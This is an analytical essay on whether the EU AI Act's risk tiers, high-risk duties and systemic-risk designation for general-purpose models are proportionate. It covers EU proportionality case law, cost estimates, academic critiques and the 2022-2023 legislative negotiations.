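# Risk tiers and systemic-risk designation in the EU AI Act: are the duties proportionate, and to what?

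## Proportionality in EU law and what the AI Act regulates

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act sorts AI products by what people use them for. It bans a few uses and sets detailed requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. For some uses it requires only disclosure (a chatbot must make clear that it is a machine), and it leaves the rest alone. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, have separate duties, with extra duties for the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Small firms and the developers of some openly published models have lighter duties. Since July 2025, a voluntary Code of Practice has set out the duties for models in more detail. In July 2026 an amending law,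 the Omnibus, delayed and trimmed parts of the Act.

EU law requires duties like these to be proportionate to their aims, and the Act has several. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment, as well as innovation, competitiveness and the legal uncertainty that slows the uptake of AI. The most severe harms are catastrophic: mass death, lasting disruption of a society, or irreversible loss of control over AI systems. A duty can fit one of these concerns well and another badly. Checking hiring software for bias does nothing about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the testing suited to such a model would ruin most makers of hiring software. The issue became practical in October 2026, when incidents at AI laboratories put the Act's enforcement to its first test, as Euronews'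 *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported.

### The three steps of the test

Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties, forbids the EU to go further than its treaty aims require, both in what a measure does and in the legal form it takes. A protocol to the Treaties also requires lawmakers to minimise financial and administrative burdens and keep them commensurate with the objective.

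Lawyers apply the principle in three steps, asking whether a measure is suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) sets out these steps for AI. It draws on workshops that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, held on how much testing it may demand. As a simpler example, suppose a town council wants to end dog bites in its park.

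A suitable measure serves a legitimate aim and does so consistently. If a council wants to protect park visitors from dogs, planting roses is unsuitable because it does not serve that aim. Requiring leads only on weekdays is also unsuitable, because it is inconsistent to let dogs run free at weekends, when the park is full.

A measure is necessary if no less restrictive one would work equally well. A total ban on dogs fails this test if a lead rule would prevent just as many bites. A milder rule that prevents only half as many bites does not show that the ban is unnecessary.

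Balance requires that a measure's burden not clearly outweigh its benefit. Suppose dog leads prevent all but one bite a decade, and only a guard at each gate, day and night, would prevent that last one. The guards are suitable, and if the council insists on zero bites, they are also necessary, because no less burdensome measure would achieve that. They are still excessive, because the burden of guarding every gate clearly outweighs the benefit of preventing one bite a decade.

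The necessity test compares a measure with alternatives that give the same level of protection, while the balancing test is about how much protection is worth having. The size of the danger therefore matters mostly in the balancing test. If the dogs carried a disease that could spread through the town, the guards might well pass that test.

The principle of proportionality binds the European Parliament and the Council of the EU when they pass laws. It also binds the Commission when it uses a power under a law, for instance when it designates a particular model as one with systemic risk. The Commission's decision can therefore be disproportionate even if the Act itself is proportionate.

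### How closely courts look

When lawmakers have made a complex political, economic or social choice, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, intervenes only if the measure is manifestly inappropriate to its aim. It applied this test in *Fedesa* (1990), when it upheld a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming.

The Commission has similar discretion on technical questions. Mougan and colleagues trace this to *TU München* (1991), a dispute about whether a university could import an electron microscope duty-free. The Court held that the Commission needs a "power of appraisal" where a procedure involves complex technical evaluations. They also cite *Gauweiler* (2015) and *Weiss* (2018), both about bond purchases by the European Central Bank. The reasoning applies fairly easily to AI, because a judge is badly placed to answer afresh, years later, a question such as whether a given model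 could help an attacker break into a power grid.

This discretion has limits. The Commission lost the microscope case because the Court held that a wide power of appraisal makes careful and impartial examination of the facts all the more important. A recent judgment in another field goes further into the substance of the Commission's assessment. On 24 June 2026 the General Court, the tier below the Court of Justice, ruled for the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation against the Commission. The Commission's technical criteria for which aircraft manufacturing counts as climate-friendly investment had excluded business jets because of their emissions per passenger-kilometre. Mondaq's *European Court of Justice Rules on Taxonomy Criteria* reports that the judges found a manifest error of assessment. The emissions figure described flying aircraft, although the rule was about making them, and the Commission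 had counted the ability to run on sustainable fuel for commercial aircraft but ignored it for business jets.

The AI Act also empowers the Commission to amend technical criteria, including those that determine which models face the extra duties. A criterion that measured the wrong thing could face the same kind of legal challenge as in *Dassault*, although that case did not concern AI and was decided more on the quality of the Commission's reasoning than on proportionality.

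No EU court appears to have ruled yet on whether the AI Act, or any provision of it, is proportionate. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified two pending cases, C-806/24 and C-245/25, as to his knowledge the first to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. Both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rest on high-risk AI. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025), C-806/24 began when a telecoms company sued a Bulgarian customer over unpaid bills. The customer objected to the automated calculation of the charges, and the Sofia District Court referred 17 questions to the CJEU. Inside Global Tech expected a judgment by mid-2026, but none appears to have been issued so far. Any judgment will concern what a trader must explain to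 a customer, not whether the Act's burdens are excessive.

The case law suggests that the Act itself will probably survive a proportionality challenge when one arrives. Its survival would show little about whether it is well aimed, because a measure can be badly aimed without being manifestly inappropriate, and judges would then have no reason to redraw it.

### Risk as the Act defines it

Under the Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs of its preamble, rules should fit the intensity and scope of the risks that AI systems can generate, so much depends on what "risk" means. Point 2 of the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The formula comes from ordinary product safety. The EU's general law on consumer products (EUR-Lex, 2026) has nearly the same wording but includes a "hazard"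 that causes the harm.

This works well for ladders and prams, because they injure people often enough for someone to count. It works less well for rare catastrophes. A hypothetical product that kills ten people every year has the same expected toll as one with a one in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million people, because multiplying probability by severity gives ten deaths a year for both. Accident records can confirm the first product's ten deaths but not the second's probability, so nobody would notice if that probability were really one in 1,000 and the expected toll a thousand deaths a year.

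The definition requires a "combination" of probability and severity, not necessarily their product, so a regulator may give extra weight to severity. It does not specify how much, or cover confidence in the risk estimate. Mougan and colleagues propose weighing that confidence alongside the estimate.

The severity of a fundamental rights breach is also hard to measure. A rejected job applicant either has or has not suffered unlawful discrimination, and it is hard to say what would make the breach twice as severe. Counting the people affected measures scale, but the law protects each of them individually.

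Article 3 defines a "serious incident" involving an AI system to include the death of a person and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but it does not define catastrophe. The definition does not grade serious incidents by severity, so an incident that kills one person falls in the same category as one that kills ten thousand.

The precautionary principle, which Mougan and colleagues also count as binding in EU law, allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm before science has established how likely it is. This can conflict with proportionality, because the balancing step weighs a measure's benefit against its burden, and the benefit of preventing a harm can't be known without knowing the harm's probability.

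### Models, systems and training compute

The Act regulates AI systems and AI models. An AI system is, in short, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is the component that does the inferring. It becomes a system only when a developer adds further parts, such as a user interface, according to Recital 97 in *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the Act kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems.

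Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose model, a software firm builds a credit-scoring tool on it, and a bank uses the tool. Under the Act, the laboratory is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the bank is the deployer. Because the tool has an intended purpose, one can identify the people its errors would hurt, namely those refused loans they could have repaid. The model has no such purpose, since it can also write code and answer questions about chemistry, and the laboratory cannot list everything that strangers will do with it. For this reason, the risk tiers, which depend on use, apply to systems, while the systemic-risk class applies to models.

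The line between AI models and AI systems is not always clear. Definitions of "AI model" across governance frameworks are sparse and often derivative, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), which makes it harder to divide duties between model providers and system providers. Article 3 of the AI Act, for example, defines a general-purpose AI model as an AI model with certain features, but the Act never defines "AI model". When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter that the product's maker added later. If that safeguard fails, it can matter a great deal whether the model's provider or the product's maker has to fix it.

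The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with limited supervision. The European Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will also be an AI system, since it usually has some form of interface, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

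The Act uses training compute to sort models. A model consists largely of numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve its predictions. This mostly involves multiplying and adding floating-point numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a total, like kilometres driven, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second.

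For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little below the 10^25 at which the Act presumes that a model belongs among the most capable. A developer can work out this number in advance from plans and invoices, but it measures only the compute used in training. More compute has generally produced more capable models, but how much harm a model can do also depends on things like who has access to it and what safeguards the developer has put in place.

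### Danger and capacity

A duty can be light because the danger is small or because the party bearing the duty is small. Lawyers ordinarily call both proportionality, but one can favor a light duty where the other favors a heavy one.

If a company of twelve people and a company of twelve thousand release equally dangerous models, duties scaled to the danger would be the same for both. If duties were scaled to capacity instead, the small company would get simpler forms, lower fees and perhaps more time, although this would not make the people its model might harm any safer. Mougan and colleagues say that in the balancing step the regulator should consider both the model's risk profile and the burden relative to the provider's size and capacity. They sensibly add that it matters how far a provider's constraints are self-inflicted. For example, a rich laboratory that leaves itself a week for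 safety tests before a launch has a weak case for leniency.

The 2026 changes to the Act tie duties more to a firm's capacity. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* adds definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and of small mid-caps, the size class just above them. Both refer to Commission recommendations that sort firms by headcount and finances, not by what their AI can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Omnibus simplifies documentation duties for both groups. This is probably harmless for most small firms, since most of them make nothing very dangerous, but it is harder to justify for those that do.

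Four questions help to establish what any particular provision is scaled to.

1. What triggers the duty? It might be the use of a system, the abilities of a model, a figure such as training compute, or a decision by the Commission. Triggers that are easy to check tend to sit further from the danger itself.
2. Which harms must the company look for? A provider that has to assess discrimination and accidents may satisfy every requirement without once considering whether its product could contribute to mass death.
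3. Does the duty grow as the possible harm grows? Any class with a single boundary treats everything above the line alike, unless something inside the class, such as deeper testing after a worrying result, makes the duty heavier for the worst cases.
4. Whom does it spare, and why? An exemption for a harmless product follows the danger. One for a small firm follows capacity, and one for openly published models may rest on their value to research or to European competitiveness. The reason matters because it shows when the exemption ought to lapse: a firm that grows loses its claim to relief based on size, whereas relief based on harmlessness should end as soon as the product becomes dangerous, however small the firm still is.

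## 2021–2024: AI systems sorted into tiers by use

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. According to its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), it had considered options from a voluntary label for trustworthy AI to mandatory requirements for every AI application. It chose mandatory requirements for high-risk applications only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It called this proportionate because burdens would fall only on AI systems likely to pose high risks to fundamental rights or safety, and other systems would face at most a duty to disclose. Industry and public authorities agreed with limiting the requirements to high-risk applications, while citizens and civil society groups were more likely to object.

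Over the next three years the Parliament and the Council changed the lists of banned and high-risk uses but kept the design. For example, ITIF's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) described the proposal as banning social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character, only by public authorities. The Act as adopted in 2024 bans it for companies too.

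### The four tiers

Article 5 bans the sale or use of AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Social scoring is banned when the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. The article also bans using AI to predict from someone's personality alone that they will commit a crime, to scrape faces from the internet for recognition databases, or to infer the emotions of employees or pupils. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except in narrow cases such as searching for a missing person. The Omnibus added a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent.

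A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already cover and that an outside body must check before sale. Medical devices, lifts and some machines are examples. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III, which names uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
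- employment
- essential public and private services, such as credit and welfare benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Being used in one of these areas does not by itself make a system high-risk. The list includes software that marks exams, for instance, but not software that draws up the school timetable.

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system listed in Annex III out of the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm. The National Law Review lists four conditions, any one of which is enough: the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format; it improves work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a recruiter's report; it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions so that someone can look into them; or it does preparatory work,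 such as translating applications. The provider makes this assessment itself and must document it. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate them.

Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and requires anyone who publishes a deepfake to say that it is artificial. These duties depend on how a system communicates, so they can also apply to high-risk systems.

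All other AI systems, including most applications from video games to business analytics, may go on the market without meeting any of the tiers' requirements. The Act only encourages their providers to adopt voluntary codes.

### One model, four uses

Suppose a laboratory licenses the same language model to four customers, who build four different products on it without changing a single parameter.

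| Use | Tier | What the tier requires |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering spam for an email service | Minimal | Nothing |
| Answering a shop's customers | Transparency | Telling customers that they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious |
| Screening CVs for an employer | High-risk | Risk management, data checks, documentation, human oversight and other duties |
| Scoring people's social behaviour and penalising them for it in unrelated settings | Prohibited | Nobody may sell or use the product |

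Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* illustrates the tiers with the same four kinds of product. The order makes sense given what each product can do to the people it is used on. A spam filter's mistake makes someone miss an email, while a CV screener's mistake can keep them from getting a job, and an employer that uses the same software for years may turn away thousands of people for the same bad reason. A social score based on behaviour in one part of a person's life can affect them in another. For instance, a landlord might refuse a tenant because software had marked her down for quarrelling online.

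Intended purpose is also a practical basis for imposing a duty, because neither the maker nor the authority needs to know how the model works inside. The maker of the CV screener knows what it is selling, and an authority can check by reading the brochure.

### What a high-risk provider must do

Article 8 requires the provider of a high-risk system to meet the requirements that follow it, in light of the system's purpose and the state of the art. For the CV screener they would look roughly like this:

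- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It then reduces them until the remaining risk is acceptable.
- **Data (Article 10).** It checks that the training and test data are relevant and representative, and looks for biases that could lead to discrimination.
- **Documentation (Article 11).** It writes a technical file that lets authorities judge whether the system complies.
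- **Records (Article 12).** The system automatically logs events, so that someone can later trace what happened to an application.
- **Instructions (Article 13).** The employer receives information about what the system is for, how accurate it is and where it is likely to fail.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The provider designs the system so that a recruiter can understand its output and override it.
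- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The system performs consistently and resists errors and tampering.

Most of this list comes from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019 and that more than 350 organisations tried out. In its full impact assessment, the Commission said that many diligent firms already worked to these standards. It left out some of the group's principles, including environmental and social well-being, because they seemed too vague for a law. The remaining requirements suit software that helps to make decisions about people, and they work well for catching faults such as a biased data set or a missing log.

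### The estimated costs

The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €100 million to €500 million in total by 2025, assuming that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Meeting the requirements would cost up to 4–5% of the investment in those applications, and verifying compliance another 2–5%.

According to a cost table in the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, meeting the requirements for a single application would cost €6,000–7,000 once and €5,000–8,000 on a recurring basis, and verification would cost €3,000–7,500. The one-off amounts are consistent with the percentages if a typical high-risk system costs about €150,000 to develop. The same document includes an opinion from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments and gave the version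 it saw a negative overall verdict.

The figures drew on the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Brussels research institute CEPS wrote with two consultancies. DataGuidance's headline, *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* (2021), made the burden look much larger. CEPS (2021) explained that the costs had to be discounted because only 10% of AI systems would have to pay them and because firms would do some of the work anyway. It accused the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with a much higher estimate, of ignoring both discounts.

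The 10% figure was a guess. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, quoted the study's caveat that the actual proportion was unknown.

The other big disagreement was over whether to count the cost of quality management systems, the internal procedures by which a firm controls how it designs and tests its products. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that setting one up costs hundreds of thousands of euros. The think tank counted this cost, but Commission staff left it out because, they said, most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* (2021) also noted that the Commission had excluded some categories of cost that appeared in its own support study.

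The Commission's assumption is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, which needs a quality system with or without the AI Act, but much less so for a start-up whose only product is a CV screener. The start-up could spend more on the quality system than on developing the product, and Voss made a similar complaint on behalf of new companies. The official estimate is therefore probably too low for the firms least able to pay.

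The Commission did not propose to exempt small firms. It wrote that they would bear similar costs to large ones because software lets even a tiny firm reach millions of people. Its 2021 proposal scaled the main duties to the danger of the use and offered small firms help with compliance, such as supervised test environments.

### Dangers that do not come from a use

The scheme works well for harms to health, safety or rights when a system's purpose makes clear who is at risk, such as job applicants or asylum seekers.

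Sorting by use does not work for a danger that comes from a model's general capabilities. Suppose the model behind the four products can also provide enough biological knowledge to help someone spread a dangerous pathogen. No company sells a product for that purpose, so Annex III has no entry for it, and nobody can say in advance who the victims would be. The model has this capability whether it is used in the spam filter or the CV screener. Moving all four products into the high-risk tier would not help much. The spam filter may give an attacker no way to query the model, yet its maker would have to write a technical file for it, while the laboratory could keep licensing the same model to others.

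Annex III comes closest to covering catastrophic risk in its entry on critical infrastructure, which includes safety components in the supply of electricity and water. A failure there could cut off a whole region. The entry covers AI that helps run a power grid but not AI that someone uses to attack it, because the attacker's AI is not a safety component.

Within the high-risk tier, providers have the same basic duties whether their system controls a power grid or screens CVs. They are supposed to apply those duties more strictly where more is at stake, but the Act has no higher tier for systems whose failure could kill thousands.

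### Ebers's case against the tiers

The usual slogan for the Act's approach is "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules". In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) argues that important parts of the Act do not follow this principle and therefore over-regulate some uses and under-regulate others. Ebers is a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu. He acknowledges support for the paper from CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, which is a reason to read the paper carefully, though not to dismiss it.

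Ebers complains that the Act does not weigh benefits. A regulator who looks only at the harm cannot tell whether a risk is worth taking. EU law on medical devices allows a manufacturer to show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks. Some opaque AI systems diagnose disease more accurately than systems that doctors can inspect, and he finds it unclear whether the AI Act would let a provider defend the opacity on that ground.

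Ebers also thinks the lists have little evidence behind them. The Commission admitted that representative data on harm from AI were scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations instead. In one of them, 85% of respondents rated human oversight as important or very important. This is evidence of what people want, not of how often unsupervised systems hurt anyone. Ebers says Parliament and Council then added further uses with little justification, and he regards the result as a political compromise.

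He also objects that the categories are closed. A tool that finds duplicate records or tidies up language can fall within Annex III because of the sector it serves, and its provider then has to show that it qualifies for the exception. A health app that does not count as a medical device, however, may escape the high-risk tier despite real risks to its users. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues made a similar criticism while the Act was still a draft. In *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, they proposed classifying each system by scenario, based on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and what safeguards exist. The same system might then be high-risk in one setting and minimal-risk in another.

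These complaints are fairly strong for ordinary products but weaker for catastrophic risks. An employer's records can show whether a screening tool discriminates, so it is fair to ask for evidence before regulating such tools. Comparable evidence about engineered pandemics would come only after a pandemic. Ebers's preferred alternative, judging each application in its context, would also miss dangers that no application was built to create. He regards the Act's separate class for general-purpose models as inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach.

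### Legal certainty and updates to the list

The best argument for closed categories is that a firm can look up its duties before it builds anything. If every system needed an individual risk assessment, a small company might have to hire a consultant to find out that it had no duties. The Commission made a related argument when it rejected separate rules for each sector: different laws might define AI differently, and a company selling to both hospitals and banks would have to work out which definition applied.

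This is a good reason to have a list, but it does not show that the right uses are on it. The list is also less certain than it looks, because the exception in Article 6(3) brings back individual assessment. A provider that relies on the exception has to decide whether its system poses a "significant" risk and may face a penalty if it is wrong.

Article 7 allows the Commission to add a use to Annex III if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. This should help if, say, a new kind of software for managing workers turns out to be harmful. The Commission must consider the benefits of the use too, which partly addresses Ebers's complaint, though he would prefer a separate test for benefits. It can also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk.

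But the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. Adding an area to cover a danger that falls outside them would require new legislation.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) offer another answer to the complaint about benefits. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, they argue that lawmakers weighed benefits when they drew up the tiers. For example, emotion recognition at work is illegal unless it serves medical or safety purposes. The intrusion is the same in both cases, so the purpose must have made the difference. In their reading, lawmakers also left most AI alone because the burden of regulating it would outweigh the gains. This shows that the Act does consider benefits, though for whole categories rather than individual systems. The provider of an unusually beneficial hiring tool cannot use its benefits to get out of the high-risk tier.

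### How much risk may remain

Teichmann thinks the duties themselves leave room for proportionality. Article 9(5) requires the residual risk of a high-risk system, meaning the risk left after the provider has taken precautions, to be acceptable; the system need not be perfectly safe. Teichmann reads this together with phrases such as "appropriate" measures and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and compares the result to the safety-engineering principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under that principle, a provider keeps reducing a risk until the burden of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

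If a small software change would stop the CV screener from rejecting everyone with a gap in their employment, the provider has to make it. If removing the last trace of a minor error would mean rebuilding the whole product, the provider may leave it and explain why. The standard also rises over time, because once other firms have learned to remove a bias cheaply, a provider can no longer call the risk from it acceptable.

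This reading is attractive and would answer much of what Ebers says about benefits and burdens, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept it. Article 9 requires reducing risks as far as "technically feasible", and many measures are technically feasible but ruinously expensive. The engineering principle comes from British law, and its place in EU law is disputed. Novelli and colleagues note that the Commission took the United Kingdom to court over a version of it in workplace safety law. The Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007 without deciding whether the principle was compatible with the EU rules.

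The reading also applies only to systems that are already high-risk, so it gives the maker of the spam filter no duties. It can give the maker of the grid controller much heavier duties than the maker of the CV screener, which is an improvement on treating the two alike.

### No published method for calculating risk

Sorting AI systems into risk tiers assumes that someone can judge how large a risk is. In August 2026, Gasiola and colleagues reported finding no specific method for calculating risk in any of the Commission's documents, from the 2021 impact assessment to its 2025 guidelines. They show that the assessment of a risk depends heavily on choices that the Act's definition of risk leaves open.

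How large a risk appears depends partly on what the assessor counts as an event. A one in 10,000 chance that a CV screener will unlawfully reject any given applicant sounds small, but if it screens 200,000 applicants a year, it will unlawfully reject about 20 of them. Both descriptions are accurate, and a provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk tier will prefer the per-applicant figure.

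Another choice is how to treat harms that have never happened. A provider that estimates probability only from past frequency will put it at zero if it has recorded no harm, so it gains by keeping poor records. Gasiola and colleagues call such practices "risk hacking" and recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations of probability.

How a regulator combines probability and severity matters most for catastrophic harms. Suppose system A has a one in ten chance each year of causing harm with a severity of 10, and system B has a one in a million chance of causing harm with a severity of 100,000. Multiplying probability by severity gives 1 for A and 0.1 for B. A regulator that regulates everything above 0.5 would therefore cover A but not B, while one that first looks for any harm with a severity above 1,000, and only then asks how likely it is, would examine only B.

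Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies this "severity-first" approach. The ban on live facial recognition by police does not depend on how probable harm is in a particular case, and under Annex III probability matters only later, through the exception in Article 6(3). But the Act's tiers sort systems by use before severity, so they don't cover a severe danger that has no listed use, even though a severity-first law should handle rare disasters well.

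Other industries do put numbers on acceptable risk. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite aviation, where the probability that a critical function such as flight control fails may be at most one in a billion per hour of operation. They propose that an authority set a comparable limit for each kind of AI system and that statistical tests check whether the system stays within it. This could work for an automatic braking system but would not help much with deliberate misuse, because the tests measure how a system responds to random disturbances, and an attacker does not behave randomly.

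### The draft guidelines of May 2026

On 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in the Act, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and the consultation on them ran until 23 June. By then the duties for high-risk systems were on course to be delayed, to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for regulated products.

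The draft makes it harder for providers to use clever product descriptions to avoid the high-risk tier. Mondaq (2026) explains that the Commission would look at a system's instructions, technical documentation and advertising together. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything, and someone could foreseeably use it to screen job applicants, its intended purpose includes that use. Forbidding this use in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing encourages it.

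For regulated products, the draft considers the consequences of failure as well as the provider's intentions. Software that a provider says only makes a gas boiler more efficient is still a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. Most smart-home devices stay outside the tier because their failure would mean a cold room or a higher bill. This approach is closer to what Ebers asks for than the bare lists are, because it depends on the actual effects of failure.

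The Commission also reads the four conditions of Article 6(3) narrowly. A provider cannot split a hiring system into small modules and claim that each performs only a narrow task. The modules count as one system if they jointly influence the decision. The same applies to an AI agent that reaches a hiring decision through a chain of minor steps.

The draft therefore addresses some of the risk hacking that worries Gasiola and colleagues, although neither Mondaq nor the National Law Review reports that it includes a method for calculating risk. It also extends the tiers further into general-purpose products than a quick reading of Annex III would suggest. But foreseeable uses count only if Annex III lists them. A general-purpose assistant can become high-risk because a manager might use it to sort CVs, but the chance that someone will use it to help build a weapon does not affect its tier.

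## 2022–2023: General-purpose models and the choice of a compute threshold

The Commission wrote its 2021 proposal with narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) explains that the maker of a high-risk system was supposed to get whatever information it needed from its suppliers and answer for the finished product. The model's supplier only had to cooperate where appropriate.

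Placing the duties on a product's maker works when the model does one job and the maker can retrain or replace it, but it works badly for a start-up that builds a CV screener on a model like GPT-4, finds that the model ranks women lower, and can neither inspect the model's training data nor change its parameters. The Mozilla Foundation argued during the negotiations that small firms should not have to fix flaws built into a model, and that some would be unable to. It wanted duties for the companies that develop the models, with the strictest duties applying to the most capable models.

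An AI system's intended use no longer described what the system could do. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, criticises lists of concrete uses as too static for the AI of 2023.

### The Council and Parliament take different routes

In the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, the chair rotates among countries every six months. According to Kutterer, Slovenia's 2021 text explicitly excluded general-purpose AI, and France's 2022 text included it. The Council adopted its position under the Czech chair on 6 December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under that position, some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes, but the Commission would settle the details later. This postponed a dispute between governments whose views were diverging.

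The Council mainly wanted to divide responsibility properly between the provider of a general-purpose system and the companies that build high-risk products on it. But a provider could escape the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. Forbidding customers to use a chatbot for hiring might prevent some discrimination, but it would not affect what information about pathogens the chatbot could provide.

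The European Parliament took longer to adopt its position, so it had half a year to observe the spread of ChatGPT. Its position of 14 June 2023 regulated the models themselves. Every provider of a "foundation model", the usual name for a general-purpose model at the time, would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have to involve independent experts and document any risks it could not remove. Developers of generative models would have the further duties of designing them not to produce illegal content and publishing summaries of the copyrighted data used in training.

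Parliament's list could cover a catastrophe, but most of it concerns rights and democratic institutions. The duties also applied to every foundation model, however weak. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, proposes reserving the full set of duties for "systemic" foundation models. It argues that the firms developing them would tend to be larger and better able to afford compliance, and that a small firm with few customers would do much less damage if it broke the rules. The argument about damage holds for faults whose harm grows with the number of customers, such as biased credit scoring, but not for a model that a single customer could use to start an epidemic.

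### The tiered proposals of autumn 2023

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then worked towards a common text in meetings called trilogues, with Spain in the Council's chair. In the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), dated 17 October, the Spanish presidency suggested three layers of duties:

- **All foundation models.** Providers would document the model and its training, evaluate it on benchmarks, and give information to companies building on it.
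- **Very capable foundation models.** Outside experts would also attack the model to find weaknesses, which is known as red-teaming, and the provider would have to assess and reduce risks, including systemic ones.
- **General-purpose systems used at scale.** Red-teaming and risk assessment would also apply to a system with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Both figures were provisional.

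The presidency justified the second layer by citing risks fairly close to catastrophe. It wrote that models with new and poorly understood capabilities might pose a risk to life or public health at large, or harm democratic processes through massive disinformation. The third layer depended on reach instead, so it would have covered an assistant with mediocre capabilities and 50 million users.

Agreement seemed close after the trilogue of 24 October. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules, and the stricter duties would mostly have affected the leading providers, few of them European. IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* reports that Parliament's chief negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted their own four criteria for "high-impact" models.

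Companies were less happy. Google (2023) wanted the Act to state only the objective and to leave the choice of which models were in scope, and how to assess them, to voluntary codes or similar forums. This would have given developers a large say in whether the duties applied to them.

The European AI Forum, a trade body for European AI firms, warned of higher costs and later product launches, as did the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies. Their *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed sorting models by openness. A developer that published its model, documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use would have only basic duties, while closed models would face outside red-teaming and audits. Openness helps researchers find flaws, but under this plan a dangerous model could escape outside testing because its developer had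 published it, and a developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

On 18 November the three governments opposed the tiers in an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself. They wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose systems and leave foundation models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

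The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and limits. It might include the number of parameters, the intended use, studies of bias and red-teaming results. Developers would face no sanctions at first. They could face them later only if they repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting themselves, and only after an observation period and an impact assessment.

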